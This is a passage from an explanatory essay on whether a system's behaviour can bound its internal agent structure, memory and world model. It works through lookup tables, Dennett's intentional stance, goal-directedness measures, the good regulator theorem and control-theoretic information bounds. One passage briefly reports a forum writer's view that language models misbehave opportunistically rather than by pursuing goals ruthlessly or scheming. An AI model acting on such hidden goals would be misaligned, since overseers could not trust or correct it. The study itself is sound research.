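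Block had suggested that infinitely divisible matter might store unlimited information. Shieber answers with the holographic principle from quantum gravity research, which limits the information in a region according to its surface area, whatever matter it contains. This lowers his estimate for the universe to about 10^120 bits. His 2014 paper on memorising machines also accounts for communication time, which he found shortens the test further. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) gives the limit as a few seconds.

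The argument requires both the random sample and the limit on storage. The answers to the questions an examiner asks take up very little space, so a machine could pass by storing only those answers if its makers knew the questions in advance. Random sampling lets the examiner draw a conclusion about the questions that nobody asked. For the same reason, Shieber argues that a transcript is poor evidence for anyone other than the examiner, because other people cannot tell whether the examiner kept to topics that the machine handles well.

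Shieber claims to have answered Block's objection to the Turing test, but leaves open whether some other objection succeeds. To conclude that a system is intelligent, he also needs the premise that anything with a general capacity for conversation, and without exponentially large storage, is intelligent. Wentworth and Altair hope to prove roughly the corresponding premise about agency, that any compact and successful system has a world model, a planner and values.

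### From "not a table" to "an agent"

Many kinds of system, such as the tally in the coin example, lie between a table and an ideal agent. An argument that excludes only tables does not show which kind a given system is.

Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, give too little attention to this middle ground. They consider someone deciding whether to walk or take the bus. A table would need an entry for every combination of weather, delays and goals, which is not feasible. They conclude that any function that reliably chooses well must encode how the value of each action depends on the circumstances, for instance that rain makes walking worse.

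Their own numbers allow a simpler system. They value exercise at +5 and getting wet at −10, so walking has an expected value of 5 − 10p when the chance of rain is p. If taking the bus is worth 0, walking is better whenever p is below one half. A system that follows this rule always makes the best choice without predicting or comparing outcomes. Someone had to compare them to find the threshold, so under Garrabrant's wider version, there would be agent structure in the rule's history, although the system itself contains only the threshold.

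Shieber adapts Block's chess player into a six-line program that takes part in two Turing tests at once and relays each judge's remarks to the other. An observer who infers a system's structure from its success and small size must therefore also know that the system gets no outside help.

Flint's objection to Wentworth's version concerns systems that do work out a plan. The coin example shows how modelling and planning merge in his design, which adjusts one plan to suit many candidate world models. Suppose the coin has just landed heads, and let the plan be the probability of betting on heads next. If the coin favours heads, a bet on heads wins three times in four and a bet on tails wins one time in four. This candidate therefore pushes the plan towards heads with a strength of 1/2, the difference between the two chances. The opposite candidate pushes the plan towards tails with the same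 strength.

The merged system weights each push by the probability that candidate gave to the head the system saw, which is 3/4 for the first and 1/4 for the second. This gives 3/8 towards heads and 1/8 towards tails, for a net push of 1/4 towards heads. Repeating the adjustment leads the system to bet on heads with probability 1. The original planner made the same bet because it calculated a 5/8 chance of heads and a 3/8 chance of tails, which also differ by 1/4. The merged system reaches this bet without calculating its overall chance of heads.

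Flint argues that the best agents need not have separate parts, since a merged system can eventually match any agent that has them. Someone with only the machine code might find it very hard to tell which part was modelling and which was planning. Altair's length limit would not obviously exclude the merged design, which may need only a short program. The merged design needs more computation, but t is the number of steps in the environment and does not limit the computation within each step.

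The objection damages Wentworth's version more than the general idea, since the merged system still evaluates plans against models of the world. Flint said it would be very interesting to show that the most computationally efficient version must separate the two. A commenter in the same discussion gave an example that suggests why it might. A computer sends out simple robots each day, finds the ones that collected the most of some resource, and makes more like them. This process improves the robots slowly, and it is hard to say where its world model or planner would be. Engineers could speed it up by training a predictor on video from the robots and then searching for designs that the predictor rates highly. This faster system clearly has a world model and a search. A limit on computing time might therefore support Wentworth's conclusion better than a limit on length, though the commenter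 suspected that natural processes may organise information in other ways.

A compact system could also be a large collection of shallow rules. In March 2026 a writer on the forum LessWrong proposed that large language models, neural networks trained on text, work this way. In 2019 the writer would have expected systems as capable as early 2026 models to pursue goals ruthlessly, but these models did not seem to. To explain this, the writer suggested that each model holds an enormous number of small circuits that overlap in the same weights. Each circuit performs only a limited number of steps in sequence, but it can use another circuit's output. Such a model would be far smaller than a full table because it could combine the same circuits differently for different situations.

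The writer's evidence comes mostly from watching models work. They often seem to try one strategy after another, and less often use the details of a failure to form a more complicated plan. When they misbehave, their actions look opportunistic rather than part of a larger scheme. This is weak evidence that they lack planners, because a poor planner might behave the same way. The writer was also unsure, leaning only 55 to 45 towards calling the models agents. One of the writer's doubts was whether circuits could cope with a sufficiently varied world, since the number that fit in a network may grow only polynomially with its width, while the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time.

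Short rules do very well in some large classes of environments, as Trémaux's method does in mazes. A proof of the conjecture would need a class in which every short collection of rules eventually performs much worse than an agent, and neither Wentworth nor Altair specifies one.

Several replies to the LessWrong post questioned whether a collection of shallow circuits is an alternative to an agent. One commenter observed that people also rely on shallow rules and have limited short-term memory, yet are still agents. Another pointed out that a single logic gate is as shallow as a circuit can be, yet engineers can combine gates to run any program, including a planner. The writer had already acknowledged that models that reason at length before answering can carry out many more sequential steps than a single circuit can. Even if every circuit in a system is too simple to plan, the system as a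 whole may still predict and compare outcomes, so a definition of the degree of agent structure would have to cover how the circuits work together.

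## The view that agency is a way of describing behaviour

Wentworth and Altair treat agency as something inside a system that its behaviour may not reveal. Daniel Dennett instead defines agency through the behaviour itself. On his account, a system is an agent if an observer can reliably predict what it will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. If he is right, an observer who knows how well such predictions work also knows to what degree the system is an agent, so there is no hidden degree of agency to bound.

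### The intentional stance

Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. He contrasts it with the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up, and the design stance, which relies on knowledge of the system's design. An observer can take any of these stances towards any system, but some will work better than others.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas someone who says the stone wants to reach the ground would still have to explain that path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple a description as "keep the temperature close to the setting". For the third example, a game-playing computer, they use the policy network of AlphaGo, a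 program that plays the board game Go. The network plays well just by reacting to the current position, without the program's usual search through future moves. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the intentional description is only that it wants to win.

The network may contain no planner, but on Dennett's view that does not count against calling it an agent. The same applies to the three systems that bet on a biased coin. An observer who assumes that a system wants to win, and believes what the flips suggest, will predict the planner, the list and the tally equally well, so all three are agents to the same degree, at least for three flips. It still makes sense to ask which of them compares outcomes, but that is a question about design. (Dennett did go beyond behaviour in the case of intelligence, since the limit on search that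 he proposed there concerns a system's mechanism.)

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. A device description states directly how a system responds to its inputs. An agent description states a goal and assumes that the system usually does whatever best achieves it. The observer begins by giving the two kinds of description equal odds, watches the system, and then applies Bayes' rule:

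P(agent | record) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

Here M_agent is the probability of the recorded actions under the agent descriptions, averaged over all the goals under consideration. M_device is the corresponding average for the devices.

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent description says that the triangle is heading for one of the balloons by the shortest route, apart from some mistakes. Each device description says that the next move depends only on the last move and on what is in the cell ahead. Four possible last moves and six kinds of cell make 24 situations, so there are 4^24 possible devices without mistakes, or about 280 trillion. The following odds come from the probabilities that Orseau and colleagues report:

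| What the triangle does | Odds |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | more than 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | about 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | about 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | about 12 to 1 for a device |

These odds, even at 98,000 to 1, measure confidence that an agent description predicts the triangle's movement better than a device description does, not how much of an agent the triangle is. That confidence can grow with every extra step. The clumsy route gets much higher odds than the direct one because its balloon is hard to reach and the record is longer. Random movement is classed as a device's only because the agent descriptions predict it slightly worse, though neither kind predicts it well.

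The result also depends on which descriptions the observer allows. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When each agent description had a single fixed goal, this path favoured the device descriptions by a factor of about a trillion. The same path favoured the agent descriptions by a factor of about 700 trillion when the goal could change along the way.

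If every possible program is allowed as a device, which might seem fairer, agent descriptions can win by only a limited factor, however long the record becomes. Suppose a program of ℓ bits has a weight of 2^−ℓ, so that shorter programs count for more. Because a program can contain a planner, any agent description can be rewritten as a device by adding the planner's code to the goal. This adds a fixed number of bits, and agent descriptions can never win by more than the factor those bits represent. A program with a planner inside it would therefore count as a device here, although it is an agent by Altair's standard.

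Orseau and colleagues suggest avoiding this by also penalising devices for computation time. They warn that this could create the opposite problem, where almost everything looks like an agent, because agent descriptions aren't penalised for the computation that planning takes. To correct for this, they suggest giving agent descriptions less weight at the start. This adjustment is reasonable, but the system's behaviour doesn't determine how large it should be.

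### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A simpler approach is to measure how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's choices. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) does this with maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which it presents as a formal version of Dennett's idea. MEG uses a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is.

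A system can pursue a goal badly, so the measure does not assume that the system is competent. For each achievable average utility, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it. These policies range from choosing at random to always choosing the best option. The score is based on whichever of these policies best predicts the system's choices.

For a single decision with k options, the score of a policy π for a utility function U is

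MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ log π_β(d | s) − log(1/k) ]

where s is what the system observes, d is the option it chooses and E_π is the average over the choices that π makes. The predicting policy is

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

and β sets how strongly it favours options with higher expected utility. At β = 0 it guesses at random, and as β grows it settles on the best option. For a series of decisions, the score adds up the corresponding terms, and the predicting policy takes later decisions into account.

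Suppose that a piece of cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right. The mouse can smell which, and it goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. Let U be 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it does not. The predicting policy then goes towards the cheese with probability q = e^β / (e^β + 1), and its average log probability for the mouse's choices is

0.9 log₂ q + 0.1 log₂(1 − q).

This is highest, at about −0.47 bits, when q is 0.9, so β is ln 9, or about 2.2. A random guess gives log₂(1/2) = −1 bit, so the mouse's score is −0.47 − (−1), or about 0.53 bits per decision.

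A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options, and a mouse that goes there half the time scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that a mouse that goes there 80% of the time scores about 0.28 bits. A mouse that avoids the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.53 bits, the same as one that goes to it 90% of the time, because the cheese's location predicts its choices just as well. The researchers mention that one could instead give the mouse that avoids the cheese a negative score.

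Doubling every utility or adding a constant to all of them does not change the score. The score is zero for any outcome that the system cannot affect. It also takes account of how easily a system could have reached the goal by accident. In an experiment on a grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues found that the best policy scored 37.8 for a goal of one square, 21.4 for two, 16.8 for three and 18.9 for four. More policies can reach a larger target, so reaching it is usually weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it.

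If the observer does not know the goal, the score is the maximum over a stated class of utility functions. In the cliff experiment, this score stayed between about 32 and 35 for all four targets. The best policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal covering only those squares predicted its moves well. The choice of class can greatly affect the score. A policy that moved at random 10% of the time scored 2.4 for the reward the experimenters had set, but 26.1 for the best utility function their search found.

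### Would the system have adapted?

A rock may block a pipe only because it happens to be exactly the right size. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that the method of Orseau and colleagues could mistake such a rock for an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does. The paper proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy in response to a change in what its actions bring about. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock does not fit it, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

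In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so one time in four it slips to the side it didn't choose. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3, so the mouse goes right. An experimenter then puts the cheese on the left nine times in ten and gives the mouse repeated trials to learn this. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts going left. The mouse would also switch if the cheese were still usually on the right but the ice usually carried the mouse to the side it didn't choose.

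A further test checks whether the mouse changes its behaviour because of what its choice brings about. The experimenter stops the choice from affecting where the mouse ends up. If the mouse was choosing for the sake of the cheese, it then has no reason to respond when the cheese moves. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure made up of such tests correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are the goals behind them. Their proof assumes that every agent responds optimally to every change, so it doesn't cover agents that respond poorly.

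*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) draws on this criterion to define "functional agency" for AI systems. The term covers how a system works and leaves aside what, if anything, it experiences.

By this criterion, a finished policy may not be an agent even if the process that produced it is. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. This means the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They draw the same distinction in reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not, because it stays fixed once training ends.

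The behaviour of a fixed policy therefore cannot reveal whether it meets the criterion in this wider sense. The policy is a single map from observations to actions, but whether it meets the criterion depends on which map would have existed if the world had worked differently. Suppose one engineer trains a policy that always goes right, and another writes the same policy by hand without considering where the cheese is. The two policies respond identically in every test, but only the trained one would have come out differently if the cheese had been on the left.

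The coin example has the same difficulty. Suppose someone changes the rules so that a bet on heads wins when the coin lands tails. The planner, the list and the tally receive only the flips as input, so all three keep betting as before. The planner might reverse its bets if someone could tell it about the new rule, but none of the fourteen histories contains such a message.

When a system can learn during the test, its behaviour does show adaptation. The mouse's policy then covers whole series of trials, including those in which the cheese keeps turning up on the left. But a table copied from the mouse's policy, up to some fixed number of trials, would switch sides exactly when the mouse does. The adaptation criterion thus excludes the rock but does not show that a system contains a planner. Adaptation that happens before the policy is finished is evidence about the policy's causal history,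 which Garrabrant's wider conjecture also includes.

### Whether agency depends on the observer

Whether the thermostat counts as an agent depends on whether the observer includes its designers. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* generalises this dependence. Abel and colleagues argue that an observer must make four choices, one for each condition they require for agency, before deciding whether something is an agent. They call the set of choices a reference frame.

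An agent needs a boundary, but there are often several reasonable places to draw one. A stick in someone's hand may be part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what they are doing with it. An agent must also be the source of its own actions, and whether a system meets that condition can depend on which variables a causal model includes. Kenton and colleagues accept that if their model leaves out a real decision but includes its immediate effects, their procedure labels the effects as decisions. MacDermott and colleagues add that the procedure can find an agent in one version of the mouse example and none in another, when the versions differ only in whether the modeller has labelled certain variables as mechanisms.

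The third condition is that an agent has a goal, and almost any behaviour fits some goal. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of keeping it at 20°, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A utility function that assigns zero to every outcome fits any behaviour. An observer therefore needs some principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. The last condition is that an agent adapts, and whether a system meets it depends on what counts as a change. A policy that gives different actions for different inputs can be described either as adapting or as following a single fixed rule.

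Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to later work. Their examples show that an observer has to make choices before judging whether a system is an agent. Their claim that these choices are arbitrary is harder to accept. Someone who wants to predict a thermostat's behaviour has good reason to prefer one description to another, and Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that frames might be selected by their predictive power.

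Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make a similar argument against MEG. Some of their counterexamples are weak. They imagine a mouse searching a grid that contains no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, and conclude that the mouse counts as directed towards the cheese. They acknowledge that its score would be zero, but reply that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid, so every behaviour is equally directed towards the cheese. A score of zero for every behaviour seems right, because unreachable cheese does not help to predict any of them. In another example, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG again gives zero, because every policy leads to the same utility, so the prediction can only be a random guess.

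The example with two mice is more of a problem. The mice are competing for a piece of cheese that both can smell, and each can see what the other does. If one walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. What a mouse should do now depends on how the other would respond, so an observer must first assume whether the mice are cooperating or competing and what each knows about the other. Methods that handle this exactly become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. It is also unclear whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry.

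Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system avoids these choices. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that this is because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. The result is weak evidence about goals in general, since the tasks were artificial and, as they say, the type of classifier may have been at fault.

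They conclude that a measurement of goal-directedness cannot be objective, because it concerns only the relation between a system and the framework used to model it. They accept that such measures can still be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings.

The definitions by MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a measure of agency can depend on observers' choices and still be exact. Once observers have agreed on the environment, the variables and the class of utility functions, the score is the solution to a mathematical problem, and everyone who solves it correctly gets the same number. Speed is also relative to a frame, but a car has an exact speed in any chosen frame.

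A mouse that always goes left scores 0 for a utility function that rewards getting the cheese, because it finds the cheese only half the time. The same mouse scores 1 bit for a utility function that rewards being on the left. The two scores are compatible because they measure the mouse's behaviour against different utility functions.

The reply works, but it leaves open which class of utility functions to choose. The score is a maximum over the class, so adding utility functions can never lower it, and a broad enough class makes the score meaningless. If utility functions can reward a system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score, including a wire that always gives the same output. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say it would not be very insightful to score a language model on the text it produces. They suggest measuring goals over variables that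 exclude the system's own actions, or penalising complicated utility functions.

### What a score bounds

An observer can obtain a lower bound on MEG from behaviour. The search for the best utility function may miss it, but the score of any utility function it finds is a lower bound for the whole class. If one function scores 26.1, the class scores at least 26.1, apart from errors in estimating how often the policy takes each action. To calculate the score, the observer must be able to run policies in the environment or know how it works, because a passive record of what happened is not enough.

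This is a bound on how well a description predicts behaviour. The formula uses only the probability of each action, not how the system chooses it, so the planner, the list and the tally get the same score for trying to win their bets. A bare lookup table, whose degree of agent structure is zero, can reach the maximum score, so a high score does not guarantee a degree above zero.

A low score does not give an upper bound on structure either. A planner may look almost random with respect to cheese if its goal involves something nobody measured. MacDermott and colleagues accept this and say that MEG measures how much evidence a set of variables provides for a policy's goal-directedness.

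Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require an agent's actions to follow causally from its own beliefs and preferences, in a way that an observer can trace. They reject the idea that predictive success is enough. In their example, a simulated agent in a T-shaped maze has explicit probabilities for what it believes and what it prefers to observe, which anyone with access to the model can inspect. A lookup table that copied this agent's choices would lack those internal states, so it would not meet their definition. Because the table and the agent behave identically, applying the definition to an unfamiliar system requires more than black-box access.

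Someone who follows Dennett could reply that this adds an unnecessary requirement, since the table is just as predictable, but that is true only for the histories the table covers. MacDermott and colleagues point out that their score applies to the conditions in which it was measured and can change when those conditions do. They also note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if a difference at the first step leads them to spend their time in different places.

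For up to three flips, the coin planner and the list have the same score. At the fourth flip, the planner keeps betting, but the list has no entry for it. On Dennett's view, the list then becomes less of an agent, because beliefs and desires no longer predict what it does. But an observer who has seen only three flips cannot predict this without finding out how the system works.

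## What successful control guarantees about information and memory

Even a lookup table has to take in observations before it can give the right answers, and often has to remember them. We can therefore use a system's behaviour to prove something about its information and memory, though not about its degree of agent structure. In several of the proofs, success means making outcomes predictable, and entropy measures how unpredictable they are. A variable with four equally likely values has an entropy of 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to find its value. A variable that always has the same value has an entropy of 0.

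### The good regulator theorem

The best-known claim of this kind comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) argued that anything that controls a system as successfully and simply as possible must be a model of it. Conant and Ashby hoped the theorem would give brain science a theoretical basis, since a brain that efficiently keeps its owner alive would have to model its surroundings.

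In their setup, the system is in some state s, the regulator makes a response r, and s and r together determine an outcome z. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, s includes the bird's flight, r is what happens in the hunter's brain, and z is whether the shot hits. The regulator is optimal if the outcomes have the lowest possible entropy.

Suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the state s with r₁, which leads to outcome z₁, and sometimes with r₂, which leads to a different outcome z₂. It could shift slightly towards the response whose outcome is already more common overall. This would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lower its entropy, but an optimal regulator has already minimised that entropy. All its responses to s must therefore lead to the same outcome, so choosing among them at random has no benefit. The simplest optimal regulator gives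 only one response to each state, so its response is a function of the state, r = h(s).

Conant and Ashby count a regulator as a model of the system if its action is a function of the system's state. But this function can be constant. For example, a dial might have four positions and a button that sets it to 0 from any of them. A regulator that always presses the button produces an outcome with zero entropy. It counts as a model of the dial by this definition, even though its action doesn't depend on the dial's position.

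The proof also gives the regulator the exact state as its input, so it is hardly surprising that the response depends on the state. Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) points out that a regulator could copy its input to its output and still count as a model. He calls the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper possibly the most misleading he has seen in mathematics. Conant and Ashby knew that the word "model" was vague, and remarked that one could seemingly make almost any such claim true by adjusting the definitions, but they believed that theirs picked out a case worth stating.

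The paper has nonetheless had a long influence. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, by Alfred Harwood of Dovetail, notes that the original paper has more than 1,700 citations and that people still debate whether it shows what its title claims.

### Repairing the theorem

Wentworth first considers a regulator that receives an input, which may reveal the state only partly, and maximizes average utility. Two inputs that imply the same probabilities for the state (the same posterior) pose the same decision problem, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. It behaves exactly like a regulator that computes the posterior and chooses its response from that alone.

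Wentworth was unsure whether this also held for a regulator that minimises entropy, because entropy depends on all the outcomes together. Suppose a regulator makes the outcome certain for each of two equally likely inputs, but the two outcomes differ. The overall entropy of the outcome is then 1 bit, so the best response to one input depends on the response to the other.

Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, showed that the result does hold. Harwood keeps the responses to all other inputs fixed and considers one input where the regulator picks at random between two actions. The distribution of outcomes is then a mixture of the two distributions that would result from always taking one action or always taking the other. A mixture never has less entropy than the average of its parts, so always taking one of the two actions gives entropy at least as low as picking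 at random. An optimal regulator without needless randomness therefore takes a single action for each input, and the same action for inputs with the same posterior. The proof also allows chance to affect the outcome, which Conant and Ashby's does not.

Harwood stresses that all these results concern behaviour. They imply that a regulator acts as if it calculated the posterior, but its internal structure only has to be compatible with that behaviour.

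Wentworth's final version does reach a conclusion about what the system stores. The regulator receives some information, keeps a summary of it, and only later learns which decision it faces. He proves that the summary must contain exactly the posterior, in some encoding, under four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two rounds, so the regulator has to keep some of it until it decides.
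- The regulator stores as little as it can while still deciding optimally.
- The possible decisions are varied enough that, for any two different posteriors, at least one decision has different best answers.

A system may need more memory when the bets it faces vary, as the biased coin shows. Suppose that the system sees two flips and then bets once on the next. It only has to remember which side to bet on, so two memory states are enough. Now suppose that it is instead offered a ticket that pays 1 if the next flip is heads, and learns the price only after the two flips. The chance of heads is 0.7 after HH, 0.5 after HT or TH, and 0.3 after TT. At a price of 0.6 the system should buy only after HH, and at 0.4 it should refuse only after TT. It therefore needs three memory states, but not a fourth, because HT and TH give the same posterior.

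A counter that stores the number of heads minus the number of tails holds just this information. By Wentworth's standard, the counter contains a model of the coin, although it stores no probabilities. "Model" here refers to the information a system keeps, however the system stores or uses it.

An observer cannot tell from behaviour whether a system meets the third condition, storing as little as possible, because a system that keeps the whole sequence of flips would answer every offer just as well. Without this condition, the memory may also contain other things, but it must still distinguish every pair of different posteriors, which is enough for a lower bound.

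### The information a controller must use

Real controllers are rarely optimal. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a bound that applies at any level of success. Let X be the state before the controller acts, A its action and X′ the state afterwards. Then

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ B + I(X; A).

The left side is the entropy that the controller removes. I(X; A) is the mutual information between state and action, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. B is the most entropy that a blind (open-loop) controller, whose action does not depend on the state, could remove. Each bit of entropy removed beyond B therefore requires at least one bit of information about the state.

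If the four-position dial from the earlier example has no button, the controller can only turn it by 0, 1, 2 or 3 places. All four positions are equally likely at the start, so the initial entropy is 2 bits. A blind controller removes no entropy, because the same turn moves four different positions to four different positions. If an observer finds that the dial's final position has an entropy of 0.5 bits, the controller has removed 1.5 bits, so its actions must carry at least 1.5 bits of information about the dial's initial position.

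One controller achieves this by turning the dial to 0 about 89% of the time and to the same adjacent position the other 11%. Its actions carry exactly 1.5 bits, so the bound cannot be improved in this case.

The proof works by grouping the cases according to the action taken, as Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), explain:

1. Consider only the cases where the controller takes a particular action a. The state then has an entropy of H(X | a).
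2. A blind controller that always took action a, and started from just those cases, would produce the same results. It cannot remove more than B, so neither can the real controller within those cases.
3. Averaging over the actions gives H(X′ | A) ≥ H(X | A) − B.
4. Someone who does not know the action is at least as uncertain about the final state as someone who does, so H(X′) ≥ H(X | A) − B.
5. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives the inequality, since H(X) − H(X | A) is the mutual information.

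B has to be the most entropy that blind control could remove from any starting distribution, because the comparison in the second step can start from any group of cases. If B were calculated only from the distribution that the observer tested, the inequality would be false. Suppose the controller picks a position on a dial. If it is right, the dial goes to 0, and if it is wrong, the dial jumps to 1, 2 or 3 at random. The dial starts at 1 or 2 with equal chances. A controller that sees the dial uses 1 bit of information and removes 1 bit of entropy. The best blind controller picks a position that is certainly wrong, which raises the entropy from 1 bit to 1.58. Using this starting distribution alone would make B −0.58, and the inequality would then limit the sighted controller to removing 0.42 bits, although it removes 1.

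The true value of B can be too large for the inequality to be useful. With the button back on the first dial, a blind controller could remove all 2 bits by pressing it. The inequality then guarantees nothing about any controller, even one that never presses the button and always turns the dial perfectly.

Even when the bound is above zero, it can be well below the truth. *Proof Explained*, a commentary on the theorem, describes a game in which a computer picks a string of five binary digits and the policy submits a string of its own. If the two match, the computer changes its string to 00000. Otherwise it leaves the string alone. The policy sees the first four digits and always guesses that the last is 1, so its actions carry 4 bits of information. How much of this an observer can establish depends on the test:

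| Test | Entropy removed | B | Guaranteed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 strings equally likely | 2.17 bits | 1 bit | 1.17 bits |
| Only the 16 strings that end in 1 | 4 bits | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| The same 16 strings, but a wrong guess randomises the string | 4 bits | 0 bits | 4 bits |

The policy is the same throughout. The observer gets a better bound by choosing starting states that the policy handles well and an environment where blind guesses do badly.

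Delvenne and Sandberg extended the analysis beyond entropy to a wider range of cost functions, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021). *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) uses description length, which applies to a single record of events and needs no probability distribution over states. Its bound is only probable, because a simple output does not guarantee that the regulator and the world share any information. If regulation shortens the shortest description of the output by Δ bits, the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator that share M bits is at most proportional to 2^(M − Δ). When Δ is 30 and M is 10, this factor is about one in a million. The calculation gives shorter programs a higher prior probability, which is an assumption about the mechanisms behind the output.

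None of these bounds shows that a controller uses its information well. Suppose a thermometer's random errors vary as much as the temperature itself, and both follow a bell curve, as in Touchette and Lloyd's version of this case. Each reading then carries half a bit of information about the temperature. A controller that corrects by the full reading replaces the temperature's variation with the thermometer's errors, so it removes no entropy. One that corrects by half the reading removes half a bit, the most its information allows. The factor of one half reflects how noisy the thermometer is, so the better controller has in some sense been fitted to its circumstances. *Proof Explained* leaves open whether a similar theorem could show that a policy models how its environment works, as well as what state the environment is in.

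### How much a system must remember

Touchette and Lloyd's basic inequality covers a single action and requires no memory. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, bounds memory. It concerns machines that read a string of symbols and then accept or reject it. Two strings belong to the same class if no continuation added to both would make the machine accept one and reject the other. The smallest machine that accepts the same strings has exactly one state for each class.

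The same reasoning applies to a policy that chooses actions. If two histories leave a system in the same memory state, the system will respond identically to whatever comes next. Histories that require different later responses must therefore lead to different memory states.

Suppose a screen shows a system one of eight symbols, goes blank for a minute and then displays a prompt to name the symbol. The blank screen and the prompt are the same in every case, so the system's answer can depend only on its state when the prompt appears. A system that always answers correctly must have at least eight possible states at that moment, or 3 bits of memory. This bound holds regardless of the system's size, its design or how economically it stores information.

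The coin example has a similar bound. After two flips, the planner, the list and the tally must each be in one of at least three states. If the third flip is tails, they all bet on heads after HH but on tails after HT. If the third flip is heads, they all bet on heads after HT but on tails after TT. Like the varying ticket prices, the third flip makes it useful for the system to distinguish these cases.

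Memory also limits how often a system can be right if it makes mistakes or acts randomly. With m memory states, a system that gives one fixed answer in each state can be right about at most m of the eight symbols. Choosing answers at random cannot raise its average success rate above that of the best fixed choice. If all eight symbols are equally likely, a system with m states therefore has at most an m/8 chance of being right. A system that is right more than half the time needs at least five states, and one that is right more than seven times in eight needs all eight.

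One could instead put two histories in the same class when they give the same probabilities for all later responses, whatever inputs follow. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) builds a machine with one state for each such class. It is the smallest machine whose current state, input and output always determine its next state. But a system whose state changes at random, in ways that its output does not reveal, can be smaller. A machine with two hidden states can have infinitely many classes of history, because each history may imply different odds of the machine being in each state. Counting classes can therefore overstate the memory of a system that uses chance, but the limit of m/8 still holds.

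*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) gives a version for imperfect policies, measuring how far a policy falls short of the best possible result on a series of bets. A policy whose memory merges two histories with different predictions must fall short on bets where the best choice depends on which history occurred. Suppose a system cannot tell HH from HT and someone offers it the ticket on heads for 0.6. Buying gains 0.1 on average after HH and loses 0.1 after HT. The system must follow the same rule in both cases, so it will sometimes miss the gain or take the loss. A small enough average shortfall therefore rules out the merger, and a richer set of bets makes it possible to recover the predictions themselves.

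### Memory outside the system

A robot could pass the eight-symbol test without remembering anything. When it sees a symbol, it walks to the matching spot among eight marked on the floor, and when asked, it looks down and names the symbol for that spot. The marks in Trémaux's maze method also take the place of memory.

These cases do not contradict the theorem, which assumes that the robot receives the same observations during the delay whichever symbol it saw. Here the robot sees a different spot on the floor for each symbol, so the 3 bits are stored on the floor.

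*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (2026) gives evidence that the environment can serve as a program's external memory without anyone intending it. The paper studies programs that learn by trial and error in environments with "artifacts", which are observations that reveal what the program must have observed earlier. On this account, a memory process can lie partly inside an agent and partly in its surroundings. The paper leaves open whether programs can learn to create artifacts on purpose.

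An observer who supplies all of a system's inputs can prevent it from storing information in its surroundings by making the inputs during the delay identical in every case. This is much harder with an animal or a robot that moves freely, because it may store information in anything it can change and later sense. The observer can then bound only the combined memory of the system and its surroundings.

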